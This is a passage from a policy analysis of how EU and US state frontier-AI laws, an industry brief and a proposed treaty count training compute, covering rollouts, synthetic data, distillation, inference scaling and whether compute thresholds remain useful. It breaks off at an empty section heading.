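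SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the total to include the compute for a model's original training run. The total must also include compute for "subsequent" fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and for "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same words. The three texts differ mainly in what legislators removed from earlier versions.

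| Law | Threshold | Work named in the total | Removed before the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | The Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | The same | A rule covering models distilled from a frontier model, and a $100 million cost test |
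| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | The same | Two sentences on who counts as the developer of a modified model |

The total "shall include" the named work, so the list may not be complete, and a court could decide that other work counts too. But the state definitions have no equivalent of the EU's general criterion, under which providers count compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, so a developer has to argue from the meaning of "trained" when an activity isn't listed.

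The count also matters more in the states than in the EU. Sexton (2026) notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the EU can designate a model for its capabilities even if it is below the compute threshold. California and New York have no explicit power to do this, and the Illinois definition also depends on compute alone. A model that falls just short of 10²⁶ is therefore not subject to the state duties, however capable it is.

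### Rollouts and reward models

The state laws give a stronger reason to count rollouts than the European Commission's guidelines do, because the laws name reinforcement learning itself. Generating attempts is a large part of what engineers call reinforcement learning, and no update can happen without it. A developer that counted only the updates would have to argue that "computing for" reinforcement learning excludes most of the GPU time it takes. That argument is weak, though still possible because no definition mentions rollouts.

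By the same reasoning, discarded rollouts seem to count, because the developer ran them during reinforcement learning, even if no update used them. Scoring rollouts with a reward model probably counts too, since the scores determine the update.

It is less clear whether the compute used to train a reward model counts. That training changes the parameters of a separate model, so it doesn't modify the model that the developer releases. A reward model also wouldn't normally be a frontier model itself, however much compute its training took, because the laws cover only models "designed for generality of output" and a reward model produces scores.

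Evaluation runs don't change the parameters, so it is hard to call them a modification. Failed experiments don't change the released model either. A developer has good grounds for leaving both out, although none of the definitions excludes them.

### Synthetic data on the other side of the line

A developer could leave the compute used to generate synthetic pre-training data out of a state count. This work comes before the original training run, so it isn't "subsequent", and it doesn't modify a model. The European Commission, however, tells providers to include the compute used to generate private synthetic data and the samples they discarded.

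If the model in the earlier EU example were ten times as large, its compute in units of 10²⁵ operations would be 7.5 for pre-training, 0.8 for reinforcement-learning updates, 1.2 for rollouts and 0.9 for private synthetic data. The state threshold is 10 units.

| What the developer counts | Total (10²⁵) | Frontier model under state law? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10.4 | Yes |
| Everything except synthetic data | 9.5 | No |
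| Pre-training and updates only | 8.3 | No |

Every total is more than eight times the EU threshold, so the same uncertainty would make no difference in the EU. Under state law, the result in this example depends on whether synthetic data counts. If pre-training had taken 8.3 units instead of 7.5 and synthetic data were excluded, the result would depend on whether the rollouts count, because the total would be 10.3 with them and 9.1 without.

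The definitions also lack the 30% margin of error that the European Commission allows. A developer with an honest estimate of 9.5 and a true total of 10.1 would exceed the threshold, and the statutory definition doesn't specify how much error is acceptable.

Developers have to estimate a model's training compute early. Under California and New York law, a "frontier developer" includes a company that has started training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. A company's status can therefore depend on its forecast of how much reinforcement learning it will do, which is harder to predict than the amount of pre-training.

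### Distilled models

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model, as well as models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute. An amendment replaced both criteria with California's definition, removing the explicit rule on distillation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

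The original rule classified the student as a frontier model because of where its abilities came from, without adding the teacher's compute to the student's. Under the amended law, a distilled model is a frontier model only if its compute exceeds 10²⁶, and the text doesn't specify whether any of the teacher's compute belongs in that total.

A court could take the deletion as a sign that legislators no longer wanted to cover distilled models. But legislators may only have wanted to match California's definition, without taking a view on distillation. The first reading seems more natural for a student model whose own training took little compute, since the deleted rule was meant to cover such models.

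Before the amendment, Curl (2025) argued in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that officials may need to count the teacher's compute. Otherwise, a developer could train a large teacher, distil it into a smaller model with similar abilities and release only the smaller one. But the teacher would still be a frontier model and its developer a frontier developer, because both definitions depend on training, not release. Curl is still right that there is a gap for the student, because the developer would owe no release report for it.

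The gap is wider when a company distils an unrelated company's model. The distilling company has not trained the teacher, so it could release the student without becoming a frontier developer.

### Building on another company's model

Fine-tuning an open model raises a similar problem. Curl thinks California seems to require a developer that fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen to include the compute Alibaba used for pre-training. On that reading, Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively, might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning it for customer service. Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could easily check whether it had.

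Curl is probably right about the model but not about the company. The pre-training counts towards the model's total because a developer that modifies an existing foundation model must include the original run. But California defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires, and New York's definition has the same wording. Airbnb would have used only the compute for its own fine-tuning.

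Illinois's definition is less clear. It covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", without stating that this person must have used all of it. A company that fine-tunes a model already above the threshold could fit that wording.

An earlier version of the Illinois bill had two sentences on modified models. One covered an unaffiliated company that modified a frontier model, if that company met the definition's requirements for the new version. The other made clear that the original developer was not responsible for the modified version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 21 May, deleted both. Neither sentence would have settled whether a modifier must count someone else's pre-training as its own compute.

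California legislators had previously considered a separate threshold for fine-tuning in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill would have covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model.

Suppose a company takes another developer's model, which was trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, and uses 4 × 10²⁵ more on reinforcement learning. The company would have exceeded SB 1047's limit. It also exceeds the EU's limit for modifiers, which is a third of the original compute, or about 3.7 × 10²⁵. Under SB 53, the result is a frontier model, but the company probably isn't a frontier developer, because it used less than 10²⁶ operations itself. The modified model could then reach the public without anyone being required to publish a report on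 it.

### Who can clarify the definitions

According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department advises the Legislature each year on changes to the definition of a frontier model, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. Curl overstates this role by writing that the department can update the definition. An earlier version of the law would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but amendments replaced this power with the annual report, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53.

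The department must consider whether developers can determine their status before training and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also consider the thresholds in federal and international rules, so its recommendations could take into account how the EU treats synthetic data. It accepted public comments until June 2026.

New York authorized a new office in its Department of Financial Services to make rules. The office will also publish a yearly report starting in 2028, in which it can recommend changes to the law. Illinois's emergency management agency will publish a similar report starting in 2029.

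Until one of these bodies acts, outsiders will have little chance to see how developers count. In New York and Illinois, a release report must list such things as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to list compute. The larger developers must also file disclosure statements on their ownership and contacts, and the New York office can require further information in them.

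From 2028, Illinois will also require the larger developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they have followed the law's rules on safety frameworks and reports. A company that never passes the threshold by its own count has no duty to hire an auditor, so the audit can't catch a developer that stays below the threshold by wrongly leaving out its rollouts.

### The federal rules behind the number

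McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the states' figure of 10²⁶ to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure is still in use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, issued another rule in January 2025. It restricted exports of advanced chips and of the parameters of certain advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers don't publish their parameters. The rule used the same figure of 10²⁶ training operations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the bureau began to rescind the rule on 13 May 2025,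 two days before companies had to comply, and told its officials not to enforce it.

A later federal order sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models but gives no compute figure. It leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The states' definition is therefore the main American one in force. Crowell & Moring add that it affects developers everywhere, since the laws apply to any company whose models are accessible to users in one of the three states.

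### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

The Frontier Model Forum has published a short brief on measuring training compute. The Forum is an industry body whose members have to do this counting. The brief attributes its principles to "expert consensus" without identifying the experts. It has no legal force, but a developer could cite it to support a choice that the state laws leave open.

Two of the Forum's principles match the European Commission's guidelines. The first is that every operation counts equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, because the Forum considers the total number of operations the main driver of capability. Chips can do more 8-bit than 16-bit operations per second, so a developer who switches to 8-bit numbers could report more operations for the same GPU-hours at the same utilisation. The second is that developers leave out operations that repeat part of the forward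 pass to save memory, since these add nothing to the finished model.

The Forum accepts two ways of calculating total compute. A developer can enter the model's architecture and training settings into a formula, or multiply chip-days by the chip's peak speed. The second method has no term for utilisation, unlike the European Commission's hardware formula. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, it would give about 25 times as many operations as the estimate based on tokens.

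An overestimate can still be useful as a first check. If chip-days multiplied by peak speed come to less than the threshold, the true total must also be below it. The Forum suggests this use but calls the formula more precise and often preferable. A developer near the threshold that does a lot of reinforcement learning would need the formula, but the brief doesn't explain how to apply it to generated text.

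The Forum would exclude discarded versions and branches of a model, reasoning that the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Under this rule, only one of the eight learning-rate runs for the larger *CantoneseLLM v2* model would count. Casper and colleagues object to this kind of exclusion.

The reasoning could also extend to discarded rollouts, although the brief doesn't mention them. Leaving them out would lower a run's operation count by a third if the developer trains once on a third of its rollouts, as in the DAPO experiments, and all the answers have the same length. But extending the reasoning to rollouts would stretch the Forum's wording, because a discarded branch is a whole version of a model, while rollouts belong to the run that produced the final version.

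The Forum treats separately trained models as one model, and adds up all their compute, only if the developer later trains them together. A chat model and a safety filter that were never trained together have separate totals. This principle suggests that in distillation, the teacher's training doesn't count toward the student's total, since the student learns from the teacher's outputs and the two don't become a single system. The brief doesn't discuss distillation, and the principle wouldn't settle which total should include the teacher's forward passes.

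Developers may also use approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. The Forum's examples are small parts of the arithmetic, such as the operations that normalise numbers between layers. For a run like R1-Zero, leaving out the rollouts would change the total by much less than 5%. In the example above, rollouts make up about 12% of the total and synthetic data about 9%, so both are too large to leave out. The extra operations for long contexts can also be too large to leave out.

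Under the last principle, if several variants of one foundation model pass a threshold, the developer would report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. The developer could choose it by benchmarks or by its own overall judgement. The Forum argues that assessing every variant would be very expensive and reveal little more. New York and Illinois go further, requiring a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys any "substantially modified version" of a frontier model.

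The brief doesn't cover rollouts, synthetic data, distillation, reward models or evaluation runs. Its principles suit a model that learns mostly from existing text, for which the hard questions are how to treat numerical precision, memory-saving techniques and abandoned versions.

The table compares the rules by their wording. "Silent" means the text doesn't mention the activity, even where its general terms suggest an answer. The EU column gives the European Commission's rules for the cumulative total.

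| Activity | EU | California, New York and Illinois | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Silent, probably counted | Silent, but reinforcement learning is counted | Silent |
| Private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Silent | Silent |
| Publicly accessible synthetic data | Not counted | Silent | Silent |
| Training a teacher model | Not counted | Silent | Silent |
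| Training a reward model | Not counted | Silent | Silent |
| Running a reward model on rollouts | Silent, probably counted | Silent, but reinforcement learning is counted | Silent |
| Evaluation runs | Not counted if purely diagnostic | Silent | Silent |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Silent | Not counted if they are discarded versions or branches |

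## Does the ambiguity make training-compute thresholds less useful?

A training-compute threshold can fail because developers count the same work differently, so that a model is above the threshold under one rule and below it under another. It can also fail because total compute, even when everyone agrees on it, may be a poor guide to what a model can do. For now, the counting rules are the smaller problem. They move few models across a threshold, and the link between compute and capability would be just as loose if every developer counted the same way. The main exception would be a model that learns mostly from text that earlier versions of it wrote.

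### How many models a change of rule would move

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They projected how much compute the world would use for AI, assumed that 30–40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

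| Threshold | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 23 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ operations | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

In the historical data, each tenfold range of model size received about ten times as much total compute as the range below it, which implies that the ranges contain similar numbers of models. The medians for the end of 2026 put 53 models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and 22 between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. If models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale around each threshold, and a new rule changes every total by the same factor, the number of models that cross the threshold is 53 times the base-10 logarithm of that factor at 10²⁵, and 22 times at 10²⁶.

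| Change in every total | Models that cross 10²⁵ | Models that cross 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.25 | 5 | 2 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 9 | 4 |
| Factor of 2 | 16 | 7 |

A factor of 1.25 is the gap in the earlier worked example between counting everything (10.4) and leaving out rollouts and synthetic data (8.3). The estimates in the table are probably too high, because a new rule would hardly change the total for a model trained with little reinforcement learning and no synthetic data. Kumar and Manning expect 40 more models to pass 10²⁵ in 2027, so growth matters far more than five disputed cases. If compute per model grows fourfold a year, a 25% difference equals about two months of growth.

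Kumar and Manning's forecast also relies on Epoch AI's database, which counts the compute used for pre-training and post-training but not for generating synthetic data. The European Commission's rules count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, so they would put somewhat more models above 10²⁵.

The definition of a single model could matter more than the treatment of rollouts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its slower and faster scenarios. It counts each large training run once, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model. But New York and Illinois require a report for every substantially modified version of a frontier model, so developers may have to file many more reports than there are runs.

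Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 contains 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, and gives numerical estimates for 25 of them. Six of the 25, including Inflection-2, Mistral Large and Pangu Ultra, were close cases, at 1.0 to 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest, xAI's Grok-3, was at 46 times the threshold. No plausible counting rule would bring a model that large below the EU's threshold, but models from leading companies can be close cases at the states' threshold of 10²⁶.

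Missing information limits outsiders more than unclear rules do when they estimate training compute. Epoch AI listed 22 further models that it believed were below 10²⁵ FLOP but couldn't rule out being above it. When it tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is larger than the factor in any row of the table above.

### Thinking longer after release

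Toby Ord's objection to thresholds would apply even if the compute were counted perfectly. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he distinguishes between using more compute to answer each user's question after a model is deployed and running a model at length during training in order to train on its output.

For deployment, Ord suggests a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

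effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much inference, it gains the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so it performs like a model trained with nearly 10²⁷ operations. The extra computation happens while the model answers questions and doesn't change its parameters, so it isn't training compute under the EU or state rules, and the model stays below both thresholds.

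Such a large increase is practical for a few questions. Suppose the model has 50 billion active parameters and normally writes 1,000 tokens per answer. Writing 10,000 times as many tokens takes about 10¹⁸ operations per answer, a millionth of the training compute, before counting the extra work for long contexts. A company could hardly offer this to all its customers, since a million such answers would take as much compute as training did, but a person who wants a few very good answers could pay for them. Ord's example is someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons.

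The main limit, as Ord acknowledged from the start, is that many methods of using more inference stop helping after a while. He thought companies were raising this limit quickly, since OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as the small o1-mini. In February 2025 he warned that the trend threatened to break the whole compute-threshold approach. By October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), he had softened "break" to "complicate". He argued that governments need not abandon thresholds, because the models trained with the most compute also benefit from longer thinking and will probably remain the most capable.

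### What benchmark results show about the trade

Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument in August 2026, during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI has an interest in the result because it has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training runs above 10²³. The agreement would work only if training compute limits what a model can do.

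The analysis combines test results published by Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The four tests cover graduate-level science, competition mathematics, very hard questions from many fields, and reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute and by the number of tokens the models wrote, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

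To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference, an increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude. But the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders. Both figures fall within the one to two orders that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023.

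The exchange rate doesn't undermine Ord's argument. One divided by 1.4 is about 0.7, the coefficient in his rule of thumb. At that rate, making up for a thousandfold difference in training compute would take about 16,000 times as much inference, close to the 10,000 in his example. Substituting inference for training may take less compute than the token counts suggest. Under the standard recipe for dividing training compute between model size and data, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters, so each token takes about a third of the operations. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take between four and five times as many operations.

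Ruiloba Portilla and Ord differ on how far extra tokens can substitute for training compute. In the benchmark data, scores for models from every half-year in the analysis stopped rising after a certain number of tokens. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations would therefore probably stop improving long before it matched one trained with 10²⁷. However, the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time, so the limit has been rising.

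OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b make a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI released them on the same day and used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. The larger model scored higher at every level of thinking. It gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents. The larger model's advantage was mostly on the harder tests, which strengthens the case for thresholds if the most dangerous tasks are also hard.

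*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar limit for 19 open models. More inference raised their accuracy up to a point, but didn't help with problems that were too complex for the model.

Neither set of results rules out Ord's example. The 19 open models gave one answer per problem, and Ruiloba Portilla's data also don't cover repeated sampling, in which a person collects many answers and filters them. Someone with a single valuable question could do this. The data are also limited, mostly cover science and other subjects with checkable answers, and rely on estimates of training compute for most closed models.

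### A model that trains its successor

Ord's concern about inference during training is that a developer could use long thinking to build a better model, and then do the same with the better model. He calls this iterated distillation and amplification. It would work as follows:

1. The developer gives a model far more computation per problem than usual, so that it can reason at length, try several approaches and check its work. Its answers are better than those it would give straight away.
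2. The developer keeps the best answers and trains a successor to produce them directly, without the long reasoning.
3. The successor starts from a higher level. When it also thinks at length, it solves problems that the earlier model could not, and its best answers train the next model.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go, is an extreme example of such a cycle. It began with a network with random parameters. For any position, the network gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Two copies of the system played 25,000 games against each other, both using the network thousands of times to search through possible moves and replies. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search rated highest and the results of the games, and repeated the process with the improved network.

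After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours it could beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, which Ord calculates was about 1,160 cycles. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, it reached 5,185 with search, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. Without search it reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. Training had given the network much of the skill that search provides, though far from all of it.

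Language models could improve in the same way only if several conditions held. Developers would need a reliable way to recognise the best answers. Go has a winner, and programs can check mathematics and code, but essays and business plans have no comparable test. Long thinking must keep producing better answers than the model gives directly, and the plateaus in the benchmark data are some evidence against that. The successor has to absorb the new skill without needing many more parameters, or each cycle will take more compute than the last. The cycles must be quick, because a language model that needed a thousand of them might take years. Even then, the gains might be confined to mathematics and programming.

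Ord leaves open whether these conditions hold. He wrote in October 2025 that no company had yet been seen to use the method successfully on language models, and he took this as a reason for doubt.

Ruiloba Portilla found only indirect evidence of a cycle in which models generate training data for their successors. Models have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the size that the standard recipe recommends for their training compute, and developers train them on more text to compensate. Smaller models need less compute to generate long reasoning for a successor to learn from. But companies also want small models because they are cheaper to serve to customers, so the same trend would appear even if nobody were running such a cycle.

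If the method did work, the choice of counting rule would matter much more than it does now. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 50 billion active parameters using 6 × 10²⁴ operations. In each cycle, the model generates a trillion tokens of reasoning, and the developer trains a successor of the same size on the best 1%. Generating the tokens takes 10²³ operations per cycle, and training takes 3 × 10²¹. After 50 cycles, the total is about 11 × 10²⁴ operations if generation counts and about 6 × 10²⁴ if it doesn't.

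The European Commission would probably count the compute used to generate the answers as compute for private synthetic data, which would put the model above 10²⁵ operations. The state laws don't mention synthetic data, so a developer using ten times as much compute could argue that only the training on the answers counts as fine-tuning, which would keep its model below 10²⁶.

Ord also worries that a company could run many cycles in private, because the EU's oversight begins only when a company places a model on the market. This is less of a problem for a model the company plans to sell in the EU, since the Commission expects notice as soon as a provider estimates that the model will pass the threshold. A model for internal use is harder to classify. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites research finding that the Act covers AI systems companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, but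 adds that nobody has worked out how the duties would apply to running them.

### What an operation of reasoning training buys

A sum of operations gives each one equal weight, but writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI argue that an operation of reasoning training adds much more capability than an operation of further pre-training. They compare GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model they believe OpenAI built on GPT-4o.

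| Test | GPT-4o | o1-high |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition mathematics) | 50% | 95% |

They estimate that the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and think that using that compute for more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

The writers acknowledge that o1-high may not be based on GPT-4o and that OpenAI hasn't published the compute for either. o1-high also thinks much longer about each question, so some of the gain comes from inference during deployment, which no count of training compute would include.

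Their other example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, is better documented. It scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, before reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. The writers put the compute for the reinforcement learning at one-fifth of pre-training. The token counts suggest it was about 0.4% of pre-training's operations. If so, the gain per operation was about 50 times what the writers assumed.

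The first operations of reasoning training probably improve a model far more than later ones. In the curve Khatri and colleagues fitted, gains become small near the ceiling. Ord cites reports that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, roughly 10²⁶ operations, without a large improvement in performance. He calls this evidence inconclusive, but it suggests that a developer couldn't keep making a model more capable while staying under a threshold just by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

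Even so, the effect is large compared with the disagreements over counting. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations could then perform like one trained with 1–4 × 10²⁵. In the earlier example, the choice of counting rule changed the total by a factor of only 1.25.

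DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-R1 achieved results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1. R1's training compute was about a third of the EU threshold, and counting its rollouts would barely change that total.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend the threshold only as a first filter, to be followed by evaluations. They think a crude measure should trigger only light duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model, along with a few precautions that a developer can drop if they prove unnecessary. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and carries out a full assessment only if it does.

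A filter of this kind has to catch the most capable models, but it doesn't need to rank them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) offers some support for using compute this way. Models with more pre-training compute sometimes score lower before post-training, but the best performance that developers reach after post-training rises much more consistently with pre-training compute. Pre-training compute is therefore a reasonable guide to how capable a model could become, even if nobody agrees on how to count post-training compute. Relying on it can still miss a capable model, as DeepSeek-R1 shows.

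The alternatives to compute thresholds are also difficult to use as a first filter. A regulator can't test a model's abilities before the model exists, and a developer may be able to lower a model's test score without making the model much less capable. Heim and Koessler argue that developers can't easily reduce compute without weakening the model, because training with less compute generally produces a less capable one.

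The growth of sample generation weakens some advantages of compute thresholds more than others. Developers can still estimate training compute in advance, though less accurately. Cloud providers can still check how many chips a customer used and for how long, but this gives only an upper limit on the operations. That limit is enough to show that most small developers are below the threshold, but not to decide cases close to it.

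The ambiguity weakens thresholds most by making them easier to evade. A developer can reduce its official total without weakening the model by moving work into a category that the rules leave out. In the EU, for example, it could train a student model on a teacher model's outputs, since the teacher's own training doesn't count. Following Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training would now make evasion even easier. For a model like Grok 4, it would leave out about half of the total, if the reports are right.

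Better counting can close some of these gaps. Ansari describes four ways around thresholds that Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more inference after release. The first three build on existing models, so a rule that counts the compute behind reused parameters, as the European Commission's does, should catch most of them. No rule for counting training compute can catch the fourth. Ansari concludes that thresholds are still useful for picking out models to examine but can't govern what happens after training.

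The effect of a counting error therefore depends on whether the law has a second test. In the EU, a disputed total only decides whether the provider or the Commission has to act first. The state laws have no second test, so if a developer leaves out rollouts or synthetic data and ends up below 10²⁶, no one has to examine the model.

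## How could the rules count this compute better?

Some reformers propose better ways to count the disputed compute, and others propose laws in which less depends on the count.

### Counting everything and itemising it

Casper and colleagues propose the most complete set of counting rules, in seven principles:

1. Count all the cost and compute that a developer spends upstream of the finished system.
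2. Leave out resources that others made and released for free.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting standards regularly, for example every three or six months.

Under the first principle, a developer counts everything the chips did, even if the model didn't need it. This includes multiplications by zero, abandoned branches and repeated forward passes. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out abandoned branches, and both the Forum and the European Commission leave out repeated forward passes. Casper and colleagues agree with the Forum about free resources. They also supported the Commission's June 2025 draft guidelines for counting teacher models, but the final guidelines exclude the teacher's training.

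Counting repeated passes avoids arguments over which operations were necessary, but it can give two identical models different compute totals. A developer that saves memory by recomputing the whole forward pass uses 8P operations per trained token instead of 6P, so its total is a third higher than that of a developer with enough memory to avoid recomputing.

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by Anthony Aguirre that argues against building superintelligence, also counts a teacher's training in full but treats discarded work differently. It doesn't count the compute spent on models that people train and then reject on human judgement. Software normally decides which rollouts to discard, so discarded rollouts would presumably count under this rule. But if a team did eight trial runs and kept the best, the total would depend on whether a person or a script chose it.

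The main difficulty with counting everything upstream is deciding which model the work belongs to. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so assigning the whole R&D compute budget to the released models would make them look about ten times as expensive. Casper and colleagues accept that basic research will always be a grey area, and they rely on the itemised report to show how each developer dealt with it. A regulator that adopted their first principle would also have to reconsider its threshold, since legislators chose 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ with much narrower totals in mind.

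For each activity in data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning or testing, the report would describe the work and its purpose, show how the developer calculated its cost and compute, and justify any estimate or exemption. A regulator could then recalculate the total under a different rule. The proposed fields would not be enough for reinforcement learning, because a single line for the whole activity would not show the rollouts separately. A regulator would also need the number of tokens generated, the number trained on and the number of active parameters in the model.

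Separate thresholds for cost and compute make it harder to stay under the limit by choosing a different kind of data. A developer that replaces model-written text with human-written text uses much less compute but spends more money. Casper and colleagues would let either threshold trigger the duties. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model only if it passed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, so a developer could have avoided the duties by undercounting either one.

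Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed reports would burden developers and could leak sensitive information. Inspectors could reduce the risk of leaks by reading the records on site.

### A separate limit for post-training

A regulator could set separate compute limits for pre-training and reinforcement learning, because a reinforcement learning operation can add far more capability than a pre-training one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that experts disagree about whether a threshold should include post-training. With separate limits, a regulator wouldn't have to choose between counting post-training compute the same as pre-training compute and leaving it out.

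*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Its draft treaty, proposed by MIRI, has three limits.

| Limit | Operations | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² | The developer must report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ | No one may use more than this in a run that trains an existing model further |
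| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ | No one may carry out a larger training run |

The post-training limit is mainly for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Developers had published the parameters of many of them, so governments could no longer stop people from running those models but could still stop anyone from changing them substantially. The treaty would therefore treat all further training of an older model as post-training, even pre-training on more web text.

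The draft treaty defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and it names reinforcement learning and self-play. Rollouts are part of that process, so they probably count, but the draft has no rule for counting them. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run shows why it needs one. At an average of 7,000 tokens per answer, the updates alone took about 0.8 × 10²² operations, which is below the Monitored Threshold. Adding the rollouts brings the total to 1.1 × 10²², so the developer would have to report the run.

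Synthetic data leaves a larger gap. The draft mentions data generation only in a list of methods used to create leading models. Inspectors would check those methods against a list of approved techniques, but only for runs above 10²² operations.

The invented developer trains each successor on the best 1% of a trillion generated tokens. If the rules count the 10²³ operations spent on generation, the first cycle exceeds the post-training limit. If they don't, the developer never has to report a cycle, because the training alone takes fewer than 10²² operations.

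The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this. It would also ban research into training methods designed to evade the limits, which might cover such a cycle, and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. At 4% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to generate a trillion tokens with this model, so the developer would have to use monitored chips. Inspectors would still have to recognise that the chips were generating training data rather than answering users. Ruiloba Portilla considers this kind of cycle a remaining challenge for MIRI's limits.

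The choice of 10²³ also rests on little evidence. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that researchers understand the gains from pre-training compute much better than those from post-training. Developers might also split the work into several runs, since the limit applies to each post-training run and the definition has no rule for adding successive runs together.

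### Adjusting the threshold to the method

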